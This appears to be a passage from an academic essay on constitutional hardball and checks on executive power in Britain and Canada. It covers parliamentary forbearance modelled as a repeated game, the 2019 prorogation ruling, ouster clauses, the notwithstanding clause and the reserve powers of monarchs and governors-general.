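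Fishkin and Pozen argue that since the mid-1990s Republicans have played constitutional hardball more often and more intensely than Democrats. They see a clear gap in fights over the federal debt limit and in restrictions on voting, but a smaller one in the obstruction of nominees to the federal appeals courts. They attribute the gap to differences in the parties' voters, donors, media, and views of government and the Constitution.

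Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, accepts that Republicans have increasingly played hardball but doubts that the pattern is lopsided. He blames both parties for one of Fishkin and Pozen's main examples, the government shutdowns that followed budget disputes between Republicans in Congress and Democratic presidents. In their reply, *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* (2019), Fishkin and Pozen say that he confuses reciprocity with symmetry, because hardball may require two sides but they need not play equally hard.

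That answers the logical point but doesn't settle the factual one. Fishkin and Pozen admit that they know of no good way to measure hardball numerically, and that their own politics may affect which examples they notice. Their thesis is plausible, but it depends heavily on which cases are chosen and how they are weighed.

### Forbearance as a repeated game

Parties face each other again after every election, so even selfish politicians can have a reason to hold back. A simple game-theory model shows when they do. Suppose a party gains c in each parliamentary term while both sides keep a norm. If it breaks the norm, it gains a larger amount, d, in that term. Its opponents then stop holding back too, and it gains only p in every later term. The weight β, between 0 and 1, is how much the party values the next term compared with the present one. Leaders who expect to leave politics soon have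 a low β.

Keeping the norm is worth

c + βc + β²c + … = c / (1 − β)

and breaking it is worth

d + βp + β²p + … = d + βp / (1 − β)

Setting the first to be at least as large as the second and multiplying both by 1 − β gives c ≥ d − β(d − p). Keeping the norm is therefore rational when

β ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

The numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| Situation | c | d | p | Lowest β at which keeping the norm is rational |
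|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents retaliate fully | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The breach also entrenches the party that commits it | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| A reform makes the breach less profitable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |

A party with a β of 0.6 would keep the norm in the first situation, since keeping it is worth 7.5 and breaking it 6.5. In the second, breaking it is worth 8.75, so the same party would break it. It would do so because the breach protects it from much of the retaliation, for example by filling a court or a second chamber with its supporters, and not because its leaders have become less patient or less decent. If p rose to 3, as much as the party gains by keeping the norm, the party would break the norm at any β below 1.

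The model leaves out a great deal. It treats a party as one person, although Boris Johnson lost office because his ministers' interests differed from his. It assumes that everyone agrees on when a breach has happened and that retaliation then lasts forever, which rules out honest disputes, apologies and repair. It also ignores that some politicians keep conventions because they think it is right. Finally, it counts only what the parties gain, even when a breach harms people who belong to neither.

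### The Commons takes over its timetable

In early 2019 Theresa May led a minority government, and MPs had twice rejected her agreement for leaving the European Union. On 25 March they voted by 329 to 302 to set aside the standing order, or House rule, that puts government business first, so that they could choose what to debate on 27 March. That day they voted on eight alternatives to May's policy and rejected them all. On 3 April they took over another day to pass a bill that required her to seek a delay to Britain's departure. The bill went through all its Commons stages that day, passing the final vote by 313 to 312. Opponents of Johnson's policy used the same method in September to pass the Benn Act, which required him to ask for another delay.

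MPs were free to do this because the House makes its own standing orders. But they broke the understanding that a government with the confidence of the Commons controls the House's timetable. The Speaker, John Bercow, helped them by departing from precedent. In January 2019 he allowed an amendment to a type of motion that MPs previously could not amend. In September he let them use an emergency debate, which normally ends without a binding decision, to take control of the timetable.

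Critics objected that MPs were making policy without taking responsibility for carrying it out, and could have voted the government out if they had no faith in it. Supporters replied that ministers control the timetable because they normally have a majority, and that May and Johnson were using that control to block what most MPs wanted. The supporters' argument is stronger on principle, because Hailsham had complained about ministers controlling the Commons, and here MPs briefly took control themselves. But they acted hastily, and a major bill that MPs pass in a day gets as little scrutiny as New Zealand's urgent legislation, whoever proposes it.

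Johnson's attempt to suspend Parliament came after the first of these takeovers and before the last, so each side could point to something the other had done first. Fishkin and Pozen note that this is typical of hardball, because claiming that the other side has already destroyed a norm makes one's own breach look less serious. The Conservative majority elected that December restored the government's control, but the method remained available. In October 2022 Labour tried to use it to force a vote on a bill to ban fracking, and the government defeated the attempt.

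### Appointments to the House of Lords

No law limits how many peers a prime minister can appoint, so the size of the House of Lords depends on forbearance. Tony Blair appointed more than 350 peers in ten years, and David Cameron more than 240 in six. In 2017 a Lords committee proposed shrinking the House to 600 members by making one appointment for every two departures. Theresa May promised restraint, but Boris Johnson did not accept the limit. In December 2020 he appointed the businessman Peter Cruddas against the advice of the commission that vets nominees, which no prime minister had done before. When Labour returned to power in 2024, it had far fewer peers than the Conservatives and appointed dozens of its own.

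These appointments resemble the second situation in the table. A peer can sit for decades after the prime minister who chose them has left office, so the prime minister's party keeps some of its advantage in opposition. The next government can respond only by appointing more peers, which makes the House even larger. The advantage is limited because the Lords can only delay most bills. A prime minister who appointed hundreds of peers at once would remove most of that delay and could threaten the Lords' full veto over bills to postpone a general election.

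### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause, lets Canadian legislatures override certain Charter rights for five years at a time. These include freedom of religion and expression, legal rights such as the right to liberty, and equality rights. A government can therefore use the clause against a minority, but it can't use it to cancel an election, because the clause does not apply to the right to vote and stand for election.

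Quebec, the only province that had not accepted the Charter, put the notwithstanding clause in every new law from 1982 to 1985, according to LEAF (2025), a women's rights group. It used the clause again in December 1988, after the Supreme Court ruled against its restrictions on commercial signs in English. The angry reaction in the rest of Canada helped to discredit the clause, and governments seldom used it for three decades. They have now used it 26 times in all, 12 of them since 2018. Provinces including Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan have used it for laws on subjects such as strikes, gender-affirming care for young people and pupils' pronouns at school (Mach, 2026, *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*).

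Many Canadian lawyers regard this as the breach of a convention that governments should use the clause only as a last resort. That is less certain under Jennings's test. The record of restraint is long but does not include Quebec's early practice. The politicians who agreed to the clause also disagreed about its purpose. Pierre Trudeau accepted it reluctantly and hoped it would rarely be used, while the premiers of Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba demanded it so that elected legislatures could have the last word. If a convention of restraint existed, it was much weaker than the rule that a British prime minister sits in the Commons.

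In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec*, decided on 27 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada considered Bill 21, a 2019 Quebec law that bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec had invoked the notwithstanding clause before any court had ruled on the law. According to the Court's summary of the case (2026), six of the seven judges found this use valid. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that an override does not need an important objective or an earlier court ruling and is not subject to "any substantive justification requirement", according to CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). All seven judges found that the law's ban on face coverings could not apply to members of Quebec's legislature, because it infringed their democratic rights, which the clause does not cover.

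Four of the seven judges also thought that a court may declare a law inconsistent with the Charter even when the clause keeps it in force. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that such declarations can "promote democratic accountability" by telling citizens which rights their representatives have overridden. Only three of the four would have issued a declaration, so the court did not. The fourth, Justice Sheilah Martin, saw no need for one because she would have struck the law down under the Charter's guarantee of sex equality. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, therefore doubts that the point is binding. The court may settle the question in a Saskatchewan case it is due to hear in March 2027.

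A declaration would put only political pressure on a government, as the court's 1981 ruling on provincial consent did, and would probably deter it less when the override is popular. Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026) points out that Quebec's voters re-elected the government that passed Bill 21. The province has also renewed the override once. Alberta's justice minister welcomed the court's decision as a "victory for the constitutional balance" (Government of Alberta, 2026) and defended the clause as a way for elected governments to respond to the people they represent. But the repeated game gives little protection to a Quebec teacher who wears a headscarf, because she belongs to a minority that cannot expect to win the next election and retaliate.

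Protest can sometimes make a government back down from using the notwithstanding clause when a court cannot. In 2022 Ontario used the clause in a law to stop education workers from striking, but abandoned the law after a major public outcry, as LEAF recounts. This did not restore the old restraint elsewhere. In 2025 Alberta used the clause to end a teachers' strike, and Koshan has examined the teachers' union's court challenge to that law.

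### Breaches that helped democracy

Forbearance preserves whatever arrangement the parties have agreed on, including an unjust one. Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge that the restraint between America's parties after the 1870s rested partly on racial exclusion. Republicans largely gave up defending Black voters in the South, which removed a major cause of conflict with Southern Democrats. For decades Southern senators also used the filibuster to block civil rights bills.

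In Britain, the threat to flood the Lords with new peers has served better purposes than its recent uses suggest. In 1832 the prime minister, Earl Grey, obtained William IV's agreement to create enough peers to pass a bill that extended the vote and abolished many seats with hardly any voters, and the Lords gave way. The same threat helped to pass the Parliament Act 1911, after the Lords had themselves broken a convention by rejecting a budget. If neither prime minister had made the threat, hereditary peers would have kept their veto for longer.

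Fishkin and Pozen accept that hardball can be justified, though they think every instance carries some risk. They credit a reply to their work, Shugerman's *Hardball vs. Beanball*, with correcting the assumption that the most aggressive tactics are also the most harmful. Shugerman reserves the term "beanball", from a baseball pitch aimed at the batter's head, for tactics that are fundamentally antidemocratic. A useful test is whether the losers can still compete fairly to reverse the result. The threats of 1832 and 1911 gave more power to voters, whereas a party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour makes itself harder to remove.

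Pozen (2019) proposes "anti-hardball" for such cases, reforms that remove the opportunity for hardball. For example, a neutral body can draw the districts, as happens in most of the world, instead of politicians. In the model, this lowers d, the gain from breaking the norm. Sometimes a breach leads to such a reform. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom that American presidents serve only two terms when he won a third in 1940, and a constitutional amendment turned the custom into law in 1951. A legal cap on the size of the House of Lords would likewise end the competition in appointments. But Parliament is unlikely to pass one without the support of the prime minister, who would give up the power to appoint more peers.

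## Courts or politics as the check on ministers, and the 2019 prorogation case

Courts can do little about constitutional hardball, which is lawful by definition, but judges decide what is lawful. In September 2019 the UK Supreme Court (2019) ruled that Boris Johnson had acted unlawfully in suspending Parliament, although his attorney general had advised that this was lawful. The ruling sharpened an older argument among constitutional lawyers about who should be the main check on ministers. Political constitutionalists favour elected politicians, who answer to Parliament and voters, while legal constitutionalists favour courts, which apply higher principles that ministers, and perhaps even Parliament, must respect.

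### The case for politics

J. A. G. Griffith, a law professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case for politics in a lecture, *The Political Constitution* (1979). He thought that people in any society have conflicting interests, that no neutral principle can settle their conflicts, and that what lawyers call rights are therefore political claims. In his view, a bill of rights lets judges make what are still political choices. Voters cannot remove judges, and he argued elsewhere that judges came from a narrow social background. Griffith wanted political decisions to be made by people who could be removed from office, with more open government and a freer press to help voters assess them.

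Later writers based the same view on republican theory, which defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. In *Our Republican Constitution* (2005), Adam Tomkins argued that Britain's main protection against such power is ministers' duty to answer to Parliament. Richard Bellamy argued in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) that reasonable people disagree about which rights exist and how to balance them, and that a majority vote treats their opinions as equal. Judges also vote when they disagree, but a court counts only their opinions.

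Hailsham's lecture contains the most serious objection to this view. If ministers control the Commons through the whips, a duty to answer to the Commons may not restrain them much. Tomkins accepted that party loyalty weakens Parliament, but he wanted to reduce the parties' control over MPs instead of relying on judges to check ministers. Reducing that control would require party leaders to give up a power they rely on.

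A majority may also mistreat a minority. Bellamy replied that majorities are shifting coalitions, so parties have reasons to seek minority groups' votes, and that courts have often failed unpopular minorities too. His first point does not apply to the asylum seekers whom Britain planned to send to Rwanda, because most of them could not vote.

### The case for courts

T. R. S. Allan, a Cambridge law professor, argues in *Constitutional Justice* (2001) and later work that parliamentary sovereignty is a doctrine of the common law, the body of law that judges develop through their decisions. In his account, the doctrine rests on ideas about equality and the rule of law, which also limit it. On this view, an Act ordering the death of all blue-eyed babies would not be law.

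Sir John Laws, then a High Court judge, made a similar argument in *Law and Democracy* (1995). Parliament cannot have made itself sovereign by passing an Act, since that Act would have authority only if Parliament were already sovereign. Laws concluded that a higher-order law must give Parliament its power, and that this law also protects democracy and basic rights. In *Parliamentary Sovereignty under the New Constitutional Hypothesis* (2006), Jeffrey Jowell argued that democracy requires more than majority rule. Elections mean little without free speech and equal treatment, and judges can protect these better than a governing majority that might benefit from restricting them.

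Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the *Jackson* case on the hunting ban, rejected the claim that judges alone established parliamentary sovereignty. He wrote in *The Rule of Law* (2010) that politicians and the public had accepted it too, so judges cannot change it by themselves. Critics also argue that principles such as equality are so broad that judges will interpret them according to their own opinions.

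Legal constitutionalists reply that judges have to give public reasons and can decide only the cases that people bring. Allan also thinks judges can nearly always interpret an Act to fit basic principles, and will hardly ever need to reject one. This makes his theory less drastic in practice, but it still doesn't explain why the judges should win if they and Parliament disagree about something fundamental.

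Loughlin (2019), in *The Case of Prorogation*, traces such disputes to different ideas of what law is. Some lawyers see it as a craft that judges learn from precedent, and that leaves political questions to others. Some see it as the will of Parliament, and others as a set of principles that limit what majorities may do. Lawyers have rigorous methods for following precedents, reading statutes and balancing principles, but no agreed method for deciding which of the three should prevail. The three usually lead to the same result, but they conflicted in the case about Johnson's suspension of Parliament.

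### How Johnson suspended Parliament

Proroguing Parliament ends its current session. Until the next one begins, neither House can debate, pass laws or question ministers, their committees cannot take evidence, and most unfinished bills lapse. Ministers stay in office and can still make regulations. A recess is milder because each House votes on its own recess, and MPs can still hold committee meetings and send ministers written questions. Parliament does not vote on prorogation; the monarch uses a prerogative power to order it on the prime minister's advice.

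Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October 2019. Johnson thought he would get better terms if the EU believed Britain might leave without an agreement, but most MPs opposed doing so. In *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister*, the Supreme Court's unanimous judgment, Hale and Reed (2019) describe how he came to suspend Parliament. On 15 August Nikki da Costa, his director of legislative affairs, recommended ending the session between 9 and 12 September and opening a new one on 14 October with a Queen's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans. She pointed out that the current session was the longest on record and that the government was running out of bills.

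Prorogations usually lasted less than ten days, and this one would last up to 34. Da Costa calculated that Parliament would lose at most seven sitting days, because MPs normally took a break for the party conferences. Johnson ticked "Yes" and added by hand that the September sitting was a "rigmarole" to show the public that MPs were "earning their crust". The Queen approved the prorogation at Balmoral on 28 August, and Johnson told his full cabinet only after he had advised her.

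Opponents had expected this, and at the end of July 75 MPs and peers, including the Scottish National Party MP Joanna Cherry, had started a case in Edinburgh. The government's lawyers had called their fears hypothetical. Once Johnson announced the prorogation, Gina Miller, who had won the 2017 case about starting Britain's departure from the EU, sued in London.

On 11 September the two courts gave opposite answers. In London, three of the most senior judges in England and Wales held that the question was not justiciable, meaning that a court had no legal standard for deciding it. A single judge in Edinburgh had held the same a week earlier, but Scotland's appeal court, the Inner House, overruled him. It found that Johnson's real purpose was to obstruct parliamentary scrutiny of the government, and declared the prorogation void.

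The Supreme Court heard both appeals from 17 to 19 September. Eleven justices sat, the largest number allowed, and they ruled unanimously against Johnson on 24 September. Lawyers call the case *Miller II* or *Miller/Cherry*.

### The court's test and its remedy

A court can ask how far a prerogative power extends and whether ministers used it properly within those limits. Judges have always answered the first question, and in 1611 they held that the king had no prerogative except what the law allowed him. They stay out of the second question for some subjects, such as defence. In the 2019 prorogation case, the Supreme Court decided that the dispute was about how far the power to prorogue Parliament extended, so the courts could rule on it.

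No statute set a limit that covered the case, so the justices derived one from two principles. The first was parliamentary sovereignty, which would mean little if ministers could stop Parliament from legislating for as long as they pleased. The government's lawyers answered, much as Dicey had, that ministers could not govern for long without Parliament, but the justices found that this offered "scant reassurance". The second principle was that ministers must account to Parliament for what they do, which they cannot do while it is suspended.

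The resulting test has three steps:

1. Did the prorogation frustrate or prevent Parliament's work of making laws and supervising the government?
2. If it did, was there a reasonable justification?
3. Were the effects serious enough for a court to intervene?

An ordinary prorogation passes easily, because a prime minister's wish to begin a new session is enough to justify a short break.

Johnson's prorogation took away five of the eight weeks between the summer recess and the day Britain was due to leave. The justices did not accept that Parliament had lost only seven sitting days, since MPs might have cancelled their conference break in such unusual circumstances, and could have kept questioning ministers in writing if they had taken it. The former prime minister Sir John Major gave unchallenged evidence that preparing a Queen's Speech typically takes four to six days. Da Costa's memorandum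 explained why the government wanted a new session, but not why it needed five weeks. The justices concluded that they had seen no reason for such a long suspension, "let alone a good reason". They therefore did not have to decide what Johnson's motive had been, although the Scottish judges had.

The court also had to consider Article 9 of the Bill of Rights, an Act from the 1680s that forbids courts to question "proceedings in Parliament". Prorogation takes place at a ceremony in the House of Lords, but the justices held that it was not such a proceeding, because MPs and peers cannot debate it or vote on it. Johnson's advice was unlawful and so had no legal effect. The royal order based on it was therefore void too, and the justices treated the ceremony as if the officials had carried "a blank piece of paper".

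In law, then, Parliament had never stopped sitting, and the justices left its two Speakers to decide what to do next. MPs returned the following day. Johnson prorogued Parliament again in October, this time for less than a week.

### Whether the court made new law

John Finnis, an emeritus professor of law at Oxford, attacked the ruling in two papers for the think tank Policy Exchange. The publisher's summary of the first, *The unconstitutionality of the Supreme Court’s prorogation judgment* (2019), calls the ruling a "historic mistake". In the second, *The Law of the Constitution before the Court* (2019), Finnis accuses the justices of turning a convention into law. Dicey's work supports him, because Dicey used prorogation to explain how conventions differ from laws. Dicey wrote that if the Crown prorogued Parliament repeatedly so that it did not meet for two years, ministers would breach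 the constitution's conventions, but no court could act until they also broke a law.

Richard Ekins, another Oxford law professor, and Stephen Laws (not Sir John), once the government's chief drafter of bills, made a different objection in Prospect's *The Supreme Court has done lasting damage to our constitution* (2019). They accept that courts can decide how far a prerogative power extends. But they object that if the power is defined to exclude unreasonable uses, judges can review how ministers use it and call this a question of extent. They also think the prorogation ruling conflicts with the 2017 *Miller* case, in which the court refused to enforce the Sewel convention. They think the main control on prorogation should be political. A government that abuses the power risks losing a confidence vote and then an election.

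Loughlin, a law professor at the London School of Economics, wrote his criticism as the judgment of an imaginary higher court. He points out that the prorogation ceremony, which the justices treated as having no legal effect, had also given royal assent to a bill on restoring the Houses of Parliament. Both Speakers ruled that the bill needed assent again, which makes it harder to argue that the justices had not interfered with parliamentary proceedings. He thinks the justices acted politically by ranking "newly-minted" principles above precedent and statute.

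Paul Craig, who also taught law at Oxford, defended the court. In *Constitutionality, Convention and Prorogation*, he agrees with Finnis that nobody can sue a minister merely for breaking a convention, but denies that a convention protects the minister from other legal challenges. He argues that if conventions kept the courts out, judges could review a minister who used a prerogative power for a bad reason without breaking a convention, but not one who used the same power for the same reason and broke a convention too. Craig also told a Commons committee that, on the critics' view, a sovereign Parliament "sits at the grace and favour of the Executive".

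Finnis is more convincing about the law before 2019. Dicey's example is very close to the facts of the case, and no court in any Westminster system had overturned a prorogation. Craig shows that judges could recognise a legal limit despite the convention, but not that they had already done so. But the limit's novelty is not enough to condemn it, because judges develop the common law. They began reviewing how ministers use prerogative powers only in the 1980s, and few lawyers now want to undo that.

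The best argument for the limit comes from political constitutionalism. If Parliament is supposed to be the check on ministers, ministers should not be able to suspend it at will. On this reading, the justices protected political accountability rather than replacing it, because they took no position on leaving the European Union and returned the matter to MPs.

Ekins and Laws would answer that Parliament had not needed protection. MPs sat from 3 to 9 September, when they could have brought Johnson down, and they used the time to pass the Benn Act. This is a good reason to doubt the justices' claim that the prorogation had an "extreme" effect. But a prime minister could prorogue at once, without giving MPs a week's warning. The justices observed that ministers might then have achieved their aim by the time Parliament could question them.

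Griffith's worry still applies to the second step of the test, because deciding whether a prime minister has a good enough reason to close Parliament is partly a political judgment. The first step, whether Parliament can meet, is mostly a question of fact. The court avoided the political judgment in 2019 because it found no reason for the length of the suspension, but a future prime minister with better legal advice will provide one.

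### How a majority can shut out the courts

Johnson lost the case while he led a minority government. After he won a majority that December, Parliament passed the *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022*, which restored the prerogative power to dissolve Parliament and call an election. Section 3 says that a court may not question:

- the exercise "or purported exercise" of the power,
- any decision "or purported decision" about it, or
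- its "limits or extent".

Lawyers call this an ouster clause, because it excludes the courts. Each phrase blocks an argument that had succeeded before. In *Anisminic* (1969), a clause protected a public body's "determination" from challenge, but the House of Lords held that a decision outside the body's powers was not a real determination, so the clause did not cover it. The word "purported" blocks that reasoning, and the words "limits or extent" block the approach in *Miller II*. According to the official explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2022), the section only confirms the position before 2011 and removes any doubt.

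The Act covers dissolution but not prorogation, so *Miller II* still applies to a prime minister who wants to send MPs home without an election. Treating the two differently makes some sense, because a dissolution lets voters judge the government within weeks, while a prorogation postpones any judgment. But a majority could give prorogation the same protection in another short Act.

Judges have hinted that they might resist a sweeping ouster clause. Lord Steyn's remark in *Jackson* about the abolition of judicial review was one such hint. In the same case, Lord Hope said that parliamentary sovereignty was "no longer, if it ever was, absolute", and Lady Hale thought the courts might even reject an attempt to put government action affecting individual rights beyond all judicial scrutiny. None of these remarks was binding.

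The court came closer to a confrontation in *Privacy International* (2019), four months before the prorogation ruling. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about the intelligence services. An ouster clause in its statute barred courts from questioning its decisions, "including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction". The Supreme Court nevertheless held by four votes to three that the High Court could correct the tribunal's errors of law, because Parliament had not excluded this clearly enough. Three of the four majority judges, led by Lord Carnwath, also saw a strong case that no wording could exclude the High Court completely, and that courts should decide how much effect any ouster clause has. Lord Sumption, dissenting, thought the words were clear.

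Parliament has since shown that a narrow clause can work. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 blocked most challenges to certain decisions of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on subjects such as immigration and tax. It left exceptions for serious faults like bad faith, and the Court of Appeal gave effect to it in 2023. The Supreme Court has never had to decide how to treat a clause with no exceptions. Tony Blair's government proposed a very broad one for asylum cases in 2003, but political resistance from senior judges and many peers preserved the courts' role, and the government withdrew the clause the next year.

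### Canada's prorogation case

Canada's courts faced the same question in 2025. On 6 January Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his Liberal Party had chosen a new leader, and that the Governor General had agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Trudeau led a minority government, and the leaders of the three main opposition parties, which together held a majority of seats, had said they would vote to remove it. Two citizens relied on *Miller II* to ask the Federal Court to declare the prorogation invalid.

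In *MacKinnon v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), the Canadian government argued that judges had no role in reviewing a prorogation. The Charter requires Parliament to sit at least once every twelve months, and the government said convention governed everything else. Chief Justice Paul Crampton of the Federal Court held that courts can decide whether a prime minister has exceeded the legal limits of the power to prorogue Parliament, and that the twelve-month rule need not be the only limit.

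But Crampton did not adopt the British test. He thought Canada's written constitution leaves judges less room to rely on unwritten principles, and that Trudeau's prorogation was far less exceptional than Johnson's. He asked only whether the two citizens had proved that Trudeau exceeded a legal limit, and decided that they had not. He added that they would also have failed the British test, because they could not point to any specific harm to Parliament's work.

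| | Britain, 2019 | Canada, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 34 days | 77 days |
| Usual length in recent times | Under 10 days | About 40 days |
| Sitting time lost | 5 of the 8 weeks before exit day, or 7 sitting days by the government's count | 5 scheduled sitting weeks |
| Deadline during or soon after | Departure from the EU on 31 October | None |
| Justification | Prime minister needed a reasonable one | Prime minister did not have to give one |
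| Result | Prorogation void | Prorogation upheld |

The opposition leaders' promises did not count as evidence that the government had lost the confidence of the House of Commons, because only a vote could show that. The last no-confidence motion, on 9 December, had failed by 180 votes to 152. Crampton also refused to consider whether a 77-day prorogation was too long or whether Trudeau should have called an election instead, because there was no legal standard for deciding either question. He doubted that Trudeau's reasons concerning the Liberal Party were a proper basis for using the power, but he could not separate them from the public reasons Trudeau also gave, such as the deadlock in the House.

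This last point makes the limit easy to avoid, because a prime minister who wants to prorogue for party advantage can nearly always add a public reason. Crampton himself found the circumstances "troubling". Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, had Parliament dissolved on 23 March, the day before it was due to return. The House therefore never held the confidence vote the opposition had promised, although a general election soon followed.

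Emmett Macfarlane, a political scientist quoted in National Magazine's *Federal Court dismisses prorogation challenge but opens the door to future attempts*, thinks courts are badly equipped to deal with the unwritten constitution. A higher court may yet rule out future challenges. Writing for the Federal Court of Appeal in *MacKinnon v. Canada (Attorney General)*, Mactavish (2026) ruled in April that the appeal no longer had any practical effect but that the court would hear it anyway, because prorogations end too quickly for an appeal to be decided in time. She gave no view on whether judges can review a prime minister's advice.

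Canadian courts, by contrast, are now much firmer than British ones on ouster clauses. The dispute again involved Trudeau, whose government chose WE Charity, which had links to his family, to run a student volunteering programme in 2020. The Canadian Press' *Judicial review of ethics ruling in Trudeau case can proceed* (2026) reports that the federal ethics commissioner cleared him of breaking the Conflict of Interest Act, and the campaign group Democracy Watch challenged this finding as legally wrong. The Act contained an ouster clause that barred courts from reviewing the commissioner's decisions on questions of fact or law.

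All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada struck down that bar in *Democracy Watch v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026). They held that the constitution guarantees courts the power to review whether public authorities have acted lawfully, and that Parliament cannot take that power away. The government had argued that MPs could oversee the commissioner's reports. Chief Justice Wagner answered that MPs can debate a report but cannot determine whether the commissioner acted within the law. A government could not use the notwithstanding clause to restore the bar, because the clause does not cover this guarantee.

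## Reserve powers of monarchs and governors-general

Reserve powers are powers that a monarch or the monarch's representative may, in rare cases, use without or against ministers' advice. On paper, they give a low-veto democracy one more person who can stop a prime minister. Canada, Australia and New Zealand share Britain's monarch, but a governor-general carries out the monarch's duties in each country, and each Canadian province has a lieutenant governor. Boris Johnson needed the Queen's approval to prorogue Parliament and Justin Trudeau needed the Governor General's, and both got it.

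### The powers and the rule of acting on advice

*Constitutional conventions* (Torrance, 2026) describes a "cardinal convention" that the monarch almost always acts on ministers' advice, which in this sense is an instruction. Ministers take responsibility for the decision because Parliament and voters can remove them, whereas nobody can vote out a monarch. The table lists the main powers and the exceptions that some constitutional experts claim.

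| Power | Usual practice | Claimed exception |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a prime minister | Appoint whoever can command the confidence of the lower house | Some judgment if nobody clearly can |
| Dismissing a prime minister | Leave the prime minister in office | A prime minister has lost the house's confidence and will neither resign nor call an election, or cannot get money from parliament |
| Dissolving parliament | Grant the prime minister's request | Another government is available, especially soon after an election |
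| Proroguing parliament | Follow the prime minister's advice | Possibly, if the aim is to escape a confidence vote |
| Assenting to bills | Always assent | Possibly, if ministers advise refusal |

According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Extra questions*, Queen Anne refused assent in 1708 on her government's advice, so her refusal is a poor precedent for a personal royal veto. In 2019 some people suggested that Johnson could advise the Queen to refuse assent to bills that MPs passed against his wishes. If the monarch had to follow all ministerial advice, the prime minister would have had a veto over Parliament.

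Monarchs and governors-general rarely have a choice when they appoint a prime minister, and officials try hard to keep it that way. Lord Sedwill, Britain's most senior civil servant in 2019, gave an example in evidence for the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The UK's constitutional safeguards* (2026). Because it was unclear whether the next Conservative leader would have the support of the Commons, he advised Theresa May to finish the leadership contest before the summer recess so that MPs could test the new government at once. Otherwise the Queen might have appointed someone who governed for weeks, lost the first confidence vote and then fought an election with the advantages of office. Boris Johnson took over on 24 July and the recess began after the next day's sitting, so MPs had very little time to test his government.

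The last British monarch to dismiss a government was William IV, who removed Lord Melbourne's in 1834 although it had a majority in the Commons. Melbourne returned to office within six months, and the episode weakened the monarchy. Blackburn (2023), in *The Formal Powers of the Royal Head of State*, argues that the monarch no longer has any personal discretion and that people should stop using the term "reserve powers". He accepts that the monarch would have to dismiss a prime minister who lost a confidence vote and then refused either to resign or to call an election. But he regards this as a duty, which falls to the monarch only because no court can dismiss a prime minister.

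Someone still has to decide when a duty applies. Petley notes that in 2019 Johnson threatened to ignore the result of any no-confidence vote. Anne Twomey, an Australian constitutional lawyer, said in evidence for the Joint Committee's *Review of the Fixed-term Parliaments Act* (2021) that Johnson's government lost every Commons vote between 3 September and 15 October. But it never lost a formal confidence vote, so it was unclear whether the duty to resign applied.

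### The Lascelles Principles

The 1950 general election left Labour with a majority of only five, and people wondered whether George VI would have to grant another election if the prime minister asked for one. Sir Alan Lascelles, the King's private secretary, answered in a letter to *The Times* under the pseudonym "Senex". He wrote that no wise sovereign would refuse a dissolution unless satisfied on three points:

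- Parliament, as it stood, could still do its work. Lascelles's words were "vital, viable, and capable of doing its job".
- Holding an election would harm the economy.
- Someone else could take over as prime minister and govern for a reasonable time with a Commons majority.

*Written evidence submitted by Professor Gavin Phillipson (University of Bristol) (FTP0020)* calls these principles "wonderfully vague". Experts disagree about which conditions still apply and whether a refusal has to meet all of them. Sedwill drops the second condition, on the economy, because any sovereign would regard that judgment as political. Robert Hazell, a professor of government, told the Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliaments Act that a refusal would be proper if the last election was too recent or if another government could command confidence. Philippe Lagassé, a Canadian political scientist, thinks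 both conditions must hold, and would count an election as recent for six to nine months. If a prime minister lost the Commons to a new coalition three years into a parliament, the monarch could refuse an election under Hazell's version but not under Lagassé's.

The monarch had no power to refuse a dissolution between 2011 and 2022, while the Fixed-term Parliaments Act was in force. The *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022* revived the old prerogative as if the earlier Act had never existed. The government's draft *Dissolution Principles* had said that a prime minister could "advise" a dissolution, which would have left the monarch no choice. After the Joint Committee objected, the *Government response to the Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliament Act Report* (UK Government, 2021) accepted the word "requests" and confirmed that the sovereign could refuse in certain circumstances.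 Kelly's *Dissolution of Parliament* (2023) records that a minister repeated this in the Commons.

Officially, the power to refuse exists again, but the government did not say when the monarch should use it. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2021) complained that the principles published with the bill did not mention Lascelles. The omission matters more because the Act bars courts from reviewing a dissolution. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Bill* (2021) warned that a prime minister might therefore abuse the power to dissolve Parliament. The Cabinet Manual could explain the grounds for refusal, but its account of elections is out of date, as Starmer (2026) acknowledged when he announced a revision in June. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the cabinet secretary aims to publish it in early 2027.

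### Two Canadian refusals

William Lyon Mackenzie King, Canada's Liberal prime minister, won fewer seats than the Conservatives in the 1925 election but stayed in office with the support of a smaller party. In June 1926, facing a vote of censure over a customs scandal, he asked the Governor General, Lord Byng, for a new election. Byng refused because the last one was only eight months earlier and the Conservative leader, Arthur Meighen, might be able to govern. King resigned and Meighen took office, but within days Meighen lost a crucial parliamentary vote by a margin of one. Byng then granted him the election he had refused King. King campaigned against Byng's interference and returned to power that September.

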